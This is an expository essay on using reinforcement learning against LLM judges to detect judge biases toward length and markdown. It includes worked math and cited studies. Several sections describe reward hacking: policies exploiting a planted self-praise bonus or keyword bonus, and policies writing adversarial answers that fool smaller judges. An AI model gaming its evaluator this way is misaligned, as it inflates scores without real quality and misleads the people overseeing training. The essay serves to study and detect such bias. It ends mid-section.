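# Training a Model Against an LLM Judge as a Test of the Judge's Bias

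## How a language model is trained against a judge

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, usually text written by another language model. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly, as using a language model to assess something against criteria fixed in advance. A judge typically returns either a score for one answer, on a scale such as 1 to 10, or a choice between two answers to the same prompt.

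Judges often choose the longer of two answers. The longer answer may contain a step or a caveat that helps the reader, or it may only repeat itself, and nobody can tell from the pair and the verdict alone whether the judge rewarded content or length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models against a common opponent, in which a model's win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answers. Either preference could explain that correlation, since an answer with more distinct words may well say more.

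In one proposed test, researchers train a model to get high scores from the judge, then evaluate its answers with a quality measure that was not used in training. If the answers get longer but do not improve on that measure, the researchers count the judge as biased toward length, meaning that it rewards length by more than length adds to quality. They can test in the same way for bias toward bold text, bulleted lists or phrasing typical of the judge's own model family.

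### Policies, reward models and judges

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. For a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y, and training changes those probabilities. When a policy becomes more verbose, it has moved probability from short answers to long ones.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases its reward on people's preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes three steps. First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and the researchers used those rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives an answer to a prompt a single numerical score. Finally,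 the fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the fine-tuned model towards higher scores.

Reward models usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards. This chance is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, so a difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the simplest form of this model is logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Such a regression gives weight to any feature that predicts the choices. If longer answers win more than half the time, the reward can increase with length, whether the labelers valued the extra content or mistook length for effort.

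Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human labelers with a language model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested two forms of it. In one, an LLM compares pairs of answers and a reward model learns from its choices. In the other, called direct RLAIF, the LLM scores every answer during training. The researchers asked it for a rating from 1 to 10 and averaged the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability it gave each, so that the reward could vary smoothly between whole numbers. Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to those of a model that had only been fine-tuned 71% of the time, against 73% for RLHF, a difference that was not statistically significant. Direct RLAIF reached 74%. Both RLAIF and RLHF made the answers longer, which may have swayed the evaluators, but both policies still beat the fine-tuned model after a correction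 for length.

Lee and colleagues estimate that LLM labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels, which partly explains why judges have spread. The other reason is that many tasks have no alternative. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests, and reinforcement learning on such checks has worked very well for reasoning tasks. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, observe that this method does not carry over easily to domains where nobody can check quality directly, and that a reward model or a judge remains the main source of supervision there. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, list creative writing, healthcare and scientific assistance among the fields where researchers now train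 against a judge with a written rubric. For agents that operate graphical interfaces, the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) presents model judges as the reward for tasks too ambiguous for fixed rules, and lists the judges' robustness under sustained optimization as an open problem.

### The objective and its optimum

Whether the reward comes from a reward model or straight from a judge, the standard objective has the same form. The policy should earn a high expected reward without moving far from where it started:

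maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here r(x, y) is the score for answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the starting policy (usually the fine-tuned model), and the expectation is over prompts and the current policy's answers. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over the same answers, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy concentrates on answers that the starting policy would rarely write. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

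The penalty exists because the reward is imperfect. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that without it, the policy may drift far from the fine-tuned model and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and that the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

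For β above zero the objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

optimal π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

For each prompt x, Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For a single prompt, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the policy in the formula. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the policy in the formula is the only one that maximizes the objective.

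Suppose that the starting policy answers a prompt briefly 80% of the time and at length 20% of the time, and that the judge scores the long answer one point higher. The formula multiplies the odds of the long answer by exp(1/β). With β = 1, its probability rises from 20% to about 40%, at a distance of 0.11 nats from the starting policy. With β = 0.25, it rises to about 93%, at a distance of 1.27 nats. The policy moves equally far whether the judge awarded the point for a useful caveat or for padding.

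Under this formula, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the policy unchanged. Uniformly generous scoring therefore has no effect, but a small difference in score between a long and a short answer does. The formula also multiplies by the starting probability, so a feature that almost never appears in the starting policy's answers needs a large reward, or a small β, to become common.

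Training runs only approximate this optimum, and some recent ones drop the penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues set β to zero by default after finding that the penalty did not improve their results. With β at zero, the optimum puts all probability on the highest-scoring answer, and in practice the size and number of the training steps limit how far the policy moves.

### PPO, GRPO, best-of-n and DPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training method developed on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO raises the probability of outputs that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest, in small steps. It compares each output's new probability with its old one, and once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1 (0.8 to 1.2 in the paper's best setting), moving further in the rewarded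 direction no longer improves the training objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the best result, runs with this band averaged 0.82 and runs without any limit averaged −0.39. PPO also trains a second network, typically of comparable size to the policy, to predict what score to expect.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed that second network. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt (64 in the original experiments) and uses the group's average reward as the expected score. The training signal for each answer is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Because of this division, a judge's slight preference for length produces as strong a signal as a large one when nothing else separates the answers. Suppose that eight answers are equally good and that the judge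 gives the four longer ones 7.5 and the four shorter ones 7.0. The longer answers get a signal of +1 and the shorter ones −1, the same as if the scores had been 9 and 2.

Best-of-n sampling optimizes against a judge without any training. The policy writes n answers, the judge scores them, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest score. The distribution of selected answers has a KL divergence from the policy of at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 3.6 for n = 100. Compute grows in proportion to n, since every prompt needs n answers and n scores, while the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Best-of-n can also only select answers that the policy already writes occasionally.

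Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one of them marked as better, and needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the closed-form optimum to show that every policy implies a reward, equal to β times the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x), plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the policy can learn directly from the pairs, much as a classifier learns from labeled examples. The labels may come from people or from a judge. In its standard form, DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, whereas PPO and GRPO sample new answers from the policy as it changes. A judge that labels pairs for DPO therefore never scores the answers that the trained policy writes.

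### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Park and colleagues invoke it to explain why policies can reach high rewards while behaving worse. For example, if the longer answers that models ordinarily write tend to be more thorough, a judge that favors longer answers will rank most pairs correctly. Training against the judge can break this link between length and thoroughness, because padding also raises the score and is easier to produce.

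Reward hacking occurs when the policy gains reward in ways that do not improve what the reward was meant to measure. Wang and colleagues write the judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias term and random noise. They define reward hacking as occurring when training raises the expected bias term while expected true quality stays flat or falls.

Their simplest example is self-praise. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on instruction-following tasks. One judge scored each answer against the task's rubric, and a second checked it for self-praise, which earned a bonus of half a point. They estimate that the model was exploiting the bonus from about step 478 on, as its total reward kept rising while its rubric score did not. On a separate instruction-following benchmark, the model scored 23.7 after training, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after the same training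 without the bonus, so the drop came from the bonus rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The effect is easy to isolate here because the researchers planted the bias and could track it separately from the rubric score. They stress that with an ordinary judge, true quality is usually unobservable and several biases operate at once.

Liu, Yu and colleagues found a similar divergence without planting anything. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard, fine-tuned smaller judges to reproduce its scores, and trained policies against the smaller judges. When the smaller judge scored answers without reasoning first, its scores for the policy kept rising while the gold standard's began to fall. Policies trained against judges that reasoned first earned high scores from the gold standard, but with adversarial answers. Yet fine-tuning had greatly narrowed the gap between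 judges that reasoned first and those that didn't on a fixed set of existing answers, and their agreement with the gold standard on those answers poorly predicted the policies they would produce.

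## What it means for a judge's preference to be a bias

To put a number on a judge's bias toward a surface feature, such as length or bold text, take two answers to a prompt x that differ only in that feature: y without it (or with less of it) and y′ with it. Let s be the judge's score and q the quality of an answer, in the same units. The bias on this pair is the rise in score minus the rise in quality:

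[ s(x, y′) − s(x, y) ] − [ q(x, y′) − q(x, y) ]

and the judge's bias toward the feature is the average of this quantity over prompts and repeated judgments. If a worked example raises both the quality and the score by one point, the bias is zero, however much the judge seems to like worked examples. If the score rises by 1.5 points, the bias is half a point. A negative value means that the judge undervalues the feature.

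A rating from 1 to 10 has no natural conversion into quality, so researchers have to calibrate it to put both in a common unit, for instance by measuring how much the score rises when a correct answer replaces a wrong one. A judge that only picks the better of two answers gives no score differences, so researchers usually build pairs that they take to be equally good and count any consistent preference as bias.

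### Correlation, shared preferences and random error

A correlation between score and length depends on the sample of answers as well as on the judge. If the stronger models in a comparison write longer answers, even an unbiased judge will give longer answers higher scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses a regression coefficient to measure how much a reward model relies on a feature. They stress that the coefficient depends on the reward model, the list of features and the set of answers, so the same reward model can have a different coefficient on other answers.

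People may also share a judge's strong preference for length. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for brief, ordinary and detailed answers to the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with reference answers. As judge, GPT-4 preferred the brief answers to the ordinary ones 16.0% of the time and the detailed answers to the ordinary ones 65.8% of the time. For human evaluators, the figures were 10.8% and 61.6%. The detailed answers were thus preferred more often than the brief ones by about 50 percentage points with the judge and 51 with people. Whether the judge's preference is a bias depends on whether people were right to prefer the detailed answers.

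Random error makes verdicts vary from one call or one pair to the next without favoring any feature. It is the noise term in Wang and colleagues' formula for a judge's score, and it averages out over many judgments, whereas a bias remains. Noise can still distort a comparison between judges and people. Suppose people and a judge both find the bulleted version of every answer slightly better, by the same amount, but only the people's choices are noisy. The people may then pick the bulleted version 57% of the time, while the judge picks it every time. The gap arises because the judge is more consistent, even though its preference is no stronger than theirs.

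### Spurious and partly informative features

Lamparth and colleagues give a formal definition of a feature that has nothing to do with quality. They fix a set of answers, a true reward R, and a list of measurable features φ₁, …, φ_K, such as length or politeness. The feature φᵢ is spurious if, on those answers,

E[ R | x, φ₁, …, φ_K ] = E[ R | x, all φⱼ with j ≠ i ]

In other words, once the prompt and the other features are known, also knowing φᵢ does not help predict the true reward. Any feature that does help in this way is "structurally relevant".

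Under this definition, length can be spurious or relevant, depending on what else is on the list. Suppose that the quality of an answer is the number of relevant facts in it, and that longer answers usually contain more of them. If the list consists of length and the number of relevant facts, length is spurious, because the number of facts already determines the quality. If the list consists of length and the number of bold words, length is relevant, because it is the best available clue to the number of facts.

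The definition also requires answers in which one feature varies while the others stay fixed. Without such answers, a feature that the others fully determine would automatically count as spurious. Lamparth and colleagues concede that this requirement is fragile for text. A very short answer has no room for many exclamation marks, bullet points or headers, so researchers cannot vary these features entirely independently of length.

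Length is their main example of a partly informative feature. It contributes directly to quality when a longer answer covers more of the question, but it is also correlated with hedging and with sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They collected 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controls for model and prompt. On posts like these, a judge that prefers longer answers may partly be preferring answers that contradict the user.

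Length generally counts as a relevant feature because of its direct contribution, and Lamparth and colleagues describe the split between relevant and spurious features as an approximation to a continuous scale. Labeling a feature relevant or spurious isn't enough to determine whether a judge is biased, because a judge can ignore a spurious feature or give too much credit for a relevant one. If 100 extra words are worth half a point on some set of questions and the judge awards two points for them, the bias is a point and a half.

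### Hard cases

Suppose a patient asks how to take a drug, and the longer of two answers adds a warning about grapefruit juice. The warning is worth one point, but the judge scores the longer answer 1.5 points higher. That is half a point too high, and we can't tell why from this pair alone. It can help to have the judge score a third answer, which replaces the warning with a sentence of the same length that only repeats the dosage. If the judge scores this answer half a point above the shorter one, it is rewarding length. If it scores the two equally, it is overvaluing the warning, which is an error about content.

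Padding is simpler in principle, because it adds nothing to quality and may lower it slightly by wasting the reader's time, so any reward for it is bias. But it is hard to tell which text is padding. Hu and colleagues split the quality of an answer into two parts. Desirability is the probability that an evaluator accepts the answer, on grounds such as correctness, consistency and toxicity, and it does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, and it grows with length. When they pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, the information stayed the same, and the tripled answer lost to the single copy more often than it won. GPT-4 as judge also marked down answers full of broad, unrelated detail, although these had about as much entropy as the ordinary answers.

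They conclude that length affects the judge mainly because longer answers carry more information. This rules out a preference for length for its own sake, but it doesn't show that the preference for detail is justified. Entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, and an unpredictable sentence can be irrelevant. The instruction to write in detail may also have changed the accuracy or clarity of the answers. In one of their examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one.

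A numbered list can improve instructions for assembling a shelf without adding content, because it makes the next step easier to find. The same format would spoil a short story. A judge might undervalue lists in instructions and overvalue them in fiction, and its average error over all prompts could then be near zero even though it was wrong on both.

Other features improve an answer up to a point and then make it worse. Suppose that an answer of L hundred words has quality 4L − L², and that the judge adds a bonus of L. Quality is highest at 200 words, but the judge's score is highest at 250. The judge correctly prefers a 200-word answer to a 100-word one, but it also wrongly prefers a 250-word answer to a 200-word one, although its bonus per word is the same in both comparisons. A straight line fitted to the quality of answers spread evenly between 100 and 300 words would be flat, suggesting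 that length makes no difference.

### Static probes of length and markdown

A static probe tests the judge on a fixed set of answers. For *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) built several sets of answer pairs to test five judges. In 50 pairs, a language model had elaborated on one answer without adding new facts. Another 25 pairs set a complete answer against the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. A third set presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headers, bullets and bold text. Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of these pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use.

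| Judge | Net preference for the longer answer, expanded pairs | Chose the complete answer over the cut one | Chose markdown, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Two human readers | – | – | 0.57 |

The net preference is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter. All five judges nearly always recognized the complete answer, but three also favored elaboration that added no facts, so those three appear to reward length as well as content. In 16 of the 50 pairs, however, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. The human readers also saw only the formatting pairs, so it is an assumption that the answers in each length pair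 are equally good.

The judge's instructions also affect the result. When Soumik told the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, GPT-4o's net preference for length went from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06. A measurement of bias therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt.

On the formatting pairs, Soumik defines bias as "a systematic preference that human readers do not share" and classifies every judge except GPT-4o as biased. The human rate comes from only 60 verdicts on 30 pairs, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.70 even when those verdicts are treated as independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 0.97 is far outside the interval, but Llama's 0.73, which also rests on 30 pairs, is hard to distinguish from the human rate. The two readers agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as if they had chosen at random. They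 may have had no consistent preference, or a weak preference for markdown that would lead a less noisy judge to choose markdown almost every time.

The preference for markdown also varied with the topic. On mathematics and reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. On creative writing, their net preferences fell to +0.25 and zero respectively, and GPT-4o favored plain prose. Soumik accepts that the judges may be responding to a real gain in readability on technical questions. The human study cannot confirm this because it reports a single rate for all topics.

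Pairs of equal quality show how a judge breaks a tie, but not whether a feature can outweigh a real error. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the latter, using correctness as the standard. For each of 2,092 questions, GPT-4o wrote a flawed version of the correct answer with a single planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing condition. It then expanded the flawed answer to about twice its length. A judge passed an item only if it chose the correct answer both before and after the expansion.

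Li and colleagues selected 245 hard items, each of which at least one of seven judges had got wrong. The pass rate on these items ranged from 10.6% for GPT-4o-mini to 84.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A low rate doesn't by itself show a length bias, because a judge also fails when it misses the error in the unpadded pair. Llama 3.3-70B passed 32.2% of the items in the padding test and 73.9% in a parallel test that polished the style of the answers instead of padding the flawed one. Both tests require a correct verdict on the same plain pair, so padding must have overturned a correct verdict on at least 41.7% of the items. On the full set, most judges scored above 90% on most of the tests.

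They also used JudgeBench, an existing benchmark of 350 answer pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One model wrote both answers in each pair, which limits differences in style, and an objective label marks the correct answer. GPT-4o picked the correct answer in both orders on only 51.1% of the pairs. Such failures show that a judge is unreliable on hard questions, but a judge that cannot find the error may be guessing or choosing by the order of the answers. Attributing the failures to length would require evidence that the judge errs more often when the wrong answer is longer.

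A static probe can show that a judge rewards a feature on pairs like those tested and, given a defensible measure of quality, that it rewards the feature too much. It does not show whether a policy in training would write such answers, or how far the policy could raise the feature before the judge stopped preferring the result. GPT-4 rejected an answer pasted three times, but it might accept one with a few redundant sentences. A probe that finds no bias is limited in the same way, since fifty pairs contain only a few of the ways to lengthen an answer. Lamparth and colleagues prove a related result, that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot certify that a bias has been removed.

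### Human preference or usefulness as the standard

Soumik measures quality by what people choose, and Li and colleagues measure it by whether the answer is correct. Whether a judge counts as biased can depend on which measure is used. GPT-4o chose markdown about as often as the human readers did, so it has no bias on those pairs if human choices are the standard. But if the formatting helped nobody understand the answers, any preference for it would be an error that the judge and the readers shared.

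The argument for human preference starts with the judge's purpose, which is to stand in for human labelers, often where no answer key exists. A reader may also prefer the fuller explanation for a good reason that no checklist includes. Hu and colleagues object on similar grounds to length-controlled win rates, which use a regression to subtract the effect of length from a judge's verdicts. They argue that length affects what people prefer, so subtracting its effect afterwards is unreliable. The correction raised the judge's win rate for the brief answers from 16.0% to 35.2%, although people preferred those answers only 10.8% of the time.

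Their own remedy is to compare each answer with a reference of similar length. With these references, people preferred the brief answers 29.6% of the time and the judge 28.4%. The two still agreed closely, but both chose the brief answers much more often than before. The human standard therefore depends on which answers researchers ask people to compare.

Whether a judge's preference counts as a bias also depends on which people it is compared with. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses under the same rubric. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement. Interviews showed that they disagreed because they used incompatible clinical frameworks, not because they were careless. A judge that matched one of these psychiatrists could look biased to another. Raters may also share a judge's weakness. Someone comparing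 two answers quickly can see which is longer and tidier, but may miss a false statement in it.

Correctness avoids these problems but covers less. Two correct answers can differ greatly in clarity, and a standard that counted only correctness would treat every reward for clarity as bias. Usefulness is a broader standard. It depends on whether the person with the numbered list finishes the shelf, or whether the person who read the longer explanation can solve the next problem. This standard fits the definition of bias best, since a feature adds to the quality of an answer only if it helps someone. It also takes the most work to apply, because researchers have to observe what people do with an answer as well as which one they choose.

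The choice of standard limits what a training run can reveal about a judge's bias. If people share the judge's preference for long answers, a policy trained against the judge may write longer answers and earn higher human ratings, even if its answers are no more useful than before. That run would show no bias if human preference were the standard.

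## The argument from optimization, premise by premise

The optimization test compares the drift of a surface feature such as length, meaning the change in its average over training, with the change in a gold measure, the quality measure that training never uses. To infer from these changes that a judge is biased toward length, researchers need six premises:

1. Training raised the judge's score.
2. The answers got longer.
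3. The gold measure did not rise.
4. The gold measure tracks quality and does not share the suspected bias.
5. The training recipe could have raised quality.
6. The judge's reward, and not the training algorithm, made the answers longer.

They conclude that the judge overvalues length.

### The judge's score as quality, bias and noise

Part of this inference is arithmetic. In symbols, the formula of Wang and colleagues for a judge's score is

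s(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(x, y) + ε

where q is quality, b is systematic error and ε is noise. Now take the average over many answers from the trained policy and subtract the average over the starting policy's answers. The noise cancels out, leaving

change in s = change in q + change in b

If the average score rose and average quality did not, b must have risen, so the judge is giving the trained policy credit that it hasn't earned. (With best-of-n sampling, researchers have to score the selected answers a second time, because selection favors answers whose first score was lucky.)

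This step doesn't require converting the judge's points into units of quality, because a change of zero is zero in any unit. That is an advantage over a static probe, which has to calibrate the judge's scale whenever the two answers in a pair differ in quality. But b includes every systematic error the judge makes, so the arithmetic shows only that some error grew. Connecting that error to length requires the remaining premises.

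### How each premise can fail

If the judge's score did not rise, the answers may have grown longer for any number of reasons, and their length is no evidence about the judge. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula that makes this precise. They study why training makes models agree more with users' false beliefs, but their result covers any measurable property φ of an answer. At the optimum of the standard objective, and with β as the weight on the KL penalty (their β is the inverse), the drift on a prompt is

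change in average φ = Cov₀( φ, exp(s/β) ) / Z

Here Cov₀ is the covariance over the starting policy's answers, and Z is the average of exp(s/β) over the same answers. If φ is the score, the covariance is positive unless all the answers score the same. So if the average score does not rise during training, either the training failed or the judge gave all the answers the same score.

If the answers did not get longer, there is no sign that the policy exploited a preference for length, but the judge may still have one. A feature that was rare at the start may have had too little time to spread. If a judge adds one point for a bulleted list and β is 1, a policy that starts with lists in 1% of its answers ends with them in only 2.7%. Average drift also misses any change that leaves the mean the same, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a policy might pad its short answers and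 trim its long ones.

If the gold measure rises, we can't infer that the judge is biased, but it may still be. On HealthBench, a set of health questions with scoring rubrics, Wang and colleagues gave their policy a bonus for using particular words. The policy learned to exploit the bonus, yet its benchmark score still rose from 42.8 to 44.4. The same training without the bonus reached 47.4, so the planted bias reduced the gain but didn't cause a loss.

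The opposite mistake is to treat an undetected gain as no gain. If the gold measure has a margin of error of three points, the answers may have improved by two points even if the measured score is flat. The score can also stay flat because a gain and a loss cancel out. Suppose the trained policy adds worked examples, which help, and invented citations, which do equal harm. The answers are longer and no better overall, but the judge may have scored the examples correctly and failed to detect that the citations were invented.

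The premise about the gold measure can fail in two ways. If the measure rewards length as the judge does, padding raises both scores and the bias stays hidden. Wang and colleagues suspect a similar problem with Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by an LLM, where a policy trained to praise itself got 10.5 and the cleanly trained one got 8.5. If the measure instead ignores part of what makes an answer good, it can stay flat while quality improves, and researchers then find a bias that isn't there. For instance, checking only the final answers to mathematics problems does not reward a clearer explanation.

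Next, suppose the recipe could not have raised quality, because the policy was already as good as it could get on those prompts or the run was too short. A higher score without higher quality still means that b rose. But a policy with nothing else to gain will follow even a tiny preference of the judge's, especially under GRPO, because of how it rescales scores. Almost any imperfect judge would fail such a test, so failing would not show that the judge ever ranks a longer answer above a better one.

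The last premise concerns the algorithm, which can lengthen answers whatever the judge prefers. For example, a training loss may penalize each token of a bad answer less when the answer is long. The formula of Shapira and colleagues has no term for such effects because it describes the exact optimum, where all drift comes from the covariance with the score. The effects arise because real training only approximates that optimum. If the algorithm did lengthen the answers, the amount of growth is not evidence about the judge. The judge's scores for the longer answers are still evidence, because a judge that scores them higher than they deserve has made an error, whatever made them long.

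Even if all six premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. The judge may overvalue another feature that tends to accompany length, such as a confident tone. Training for confidence then lengthens the answers as a side effect, so the judge's reward does cause the added length. But this judge would have no preference between two answers that differ only in length.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how large these effects can be. Suppose that among the starting policy's answers to a prompt, quality q and length L are jointly normal, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Longer answers are better on average only because answers with more content tend to be longer. The judge's score is q + 0.3L, so its bias is 0.3 points per standard deviation of length. The coefficient β is 0.5.

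Lamparth and colleagues give a closed form for the optimal policy when the features are normally distributed and the score is a weighted sum of them. This policy keeps all the variances and correlations, and shifts each feature's mean by the feature's covariance with the score, divided by β. The covariance of quality and length is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. The covariance of quality with the score is therefore 0.2² + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.07, so average quality rises by 0.14. The covariance of length with the score is 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4, so average length rises by 0.8. The KL divergence is the variance of the score divided by 2β², which is 0.19 / 0.5 = 0.38 nats.

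An unbiased judge, whose score is q, takes the policy to the same KL divergence when β is about 0.23. For comparison, a third judge adds to q an error with a variance of 0.15. This error is unrelated to length or quality and is the same every time the judge scores a given answer. A fourth judge adds 0.3T to q, where T is confidence of tone. T has a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.5 with length and none with quality. All four rows are for a KL divergence of 0.38 nats.

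| Judge's score | Change in quality | Change in length | Length gained per unit of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | +0.174 | +0.436 | 2.5 |
| q + 0.3L | +0.140 | +0.800 | 5.7 |
| q + unrelated error | +0.080 | +0.200 | 2.5 |
| q + 0.3T | +0.097 | +0.604 | 6.3 |

Answers grow longer even under the unbiased judge, by more than half as much as under the length-biased judge, so growth in length alone is not evidence of bias. Quality also rises under the biased judge, as it did in the HealthBench run, so a researcher who waited for a flat gold measure would miss the bias. Quality would stay flat in this example only if its correlation with length were about −0.67 in the starting policy's answers, meaning that longer answers were usually worse.

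The signs of a length bias are that a model trained against the judge writes answers that are longer and lower in quality than those of a model trained against an unbiased judge to the same KL divergence. Unrelated error in the judge also reduces the gain in quality, but it reduces the gain in length by the same proportion. The judge that overvalues a confident tone produces both signs even though it gives no credit for length. To tell the two biased judges apart, researchers need answers that vary in length but not in tone.

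Equal KL divergence is a fair basis for comparison only within one training method. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimization. They point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold score.

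Training against the biased judge produces 0.14 / 0.174 = 0.80 of the quality gain from training against the unbiased one. This ratio equals the correlation between the biased judge's score and quality before training, 0.07 / (0.2 × √0.19). The equality holds for any weighted sum of normally distributed features, because at a fixed KL divergence each feature moves in proportion to its correlation with the score. In this case, a researcher could have calculated every number in the table without any training, from a sample of the starting policy's answers with judge and gold scores for each.

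The sample must come from the policy that will be trained. Lamparth and colleagues prove their result about fixed sets of answers with this kind of normal distribution. They vary only the starting policy and keep the same reward model, correction for one bias and set of test answers. The correction succeeds with one starting policy, shifts the bias to another feature with a second and lowers true quality with a third, although every score on the test answers is identical across the three. A correlation measured on other models' answers can therefore be misleading even when every relation is linear.

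### Where training adds information

Training can reveal more than a correlation does when the relation between length and quality is nonlinear. The judge in the earlier example adds a bonus of L to an answer of L hundred words with quality 4L − L². If training moves the policy from 150 words to 250, the score rises from 5.25 to 6.25, while quality is 3.75 at both lengths. A static probe that counted wrong verdicts on the starting policy's answers would have found none, because the judge ranks answers between 100 and 200 words correctly.

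However, the bonus existed before training. From 100 to 200 words, the score rises by two points while quality rises by one, so a probe with calibrated scores would have detected the bias without training. Training showed where the bias starts to produce wrong verdicts.

Rare answers with very high scores are harder to find in advance. Shapira and colleagues note that such answers can reverse the direction of drift as optimization gets stronger, because exp(s/β) gives very high scores more and more weight as β falls. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers are short and all score 5. The other half are long, and 98% of those score 4.8 while 2% score 9. Long answers average 4.88, so the judge appears to prefer short ones slightly. With β = 10, training lowers the share of long answers from 50% to 49.8%. With β = 1, it raises their share to 65%, and the share of all answers that score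 9 rises from 1% to 38%.

Best-of-n sampling shows a similar reversal. It uses only the ranking of the scores, so the exceptional long answers would have the same effect if they scored 5.1. With n = 16, the share of long answers falls to 15%, because most groups of 16 contain a short answer and no exceptional long one. With n = 100, it rises to 63%. A researcher who examined 50 answers by hand would have a 61% chance of seeing no exceptional ones.

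The coefficient that a static audit estimates for a feature can also change sign depending on which answers are used. Lamparth and colleagues simulate a reward model whose score includes both a feature and its square, then use linear regression to estimate the feature's coefficient. It is +1.0 on answers centered at the starting policy's average and −1.4 on answers centered 1.5 standard deviations lower. Correcting the reward model using the second set of answers would adjust it in the wrong direction for the first.

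Finally, training can reach answers that no practical sample contains. In theory the optimal policy only reweights what the starting policy could write, but an answer with a probability of one in a billion will not appear in a static probe. Reinforcement learning reaches such answers in stages, since each step samples from a policy that earlier steps have changed. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching closer to the starting policy than reinforcement learning does. Even with n = 60,000, it moved only about 10 nats away.

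### Three conclusions and four kinds of Goodhart effect

If training raises scores and lengthens answers without improving quality, the result can support three conclusions. The judge may overvalue length in ordinary comparisons, between answers like those the starting policy writes. It may compare those answers correctly and err only on unusual ones that training produced, such as answers three times the normal length. Or it may accept some wrong answers, in which case the extra length may be a coincidence.

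If a judge overvalues length in ordinary comparisons, its existing rankings of models are suspect. If it errs only on extreme answers, most of those rankings still hold, but the judge is dangerous to use as a reward. A judge that accepts wrong answers needs a better way to check them, and correcting for length may not help.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways optimizing a measure can stop it from tracking the goal. Separating them helps show which findings support which conclusion.

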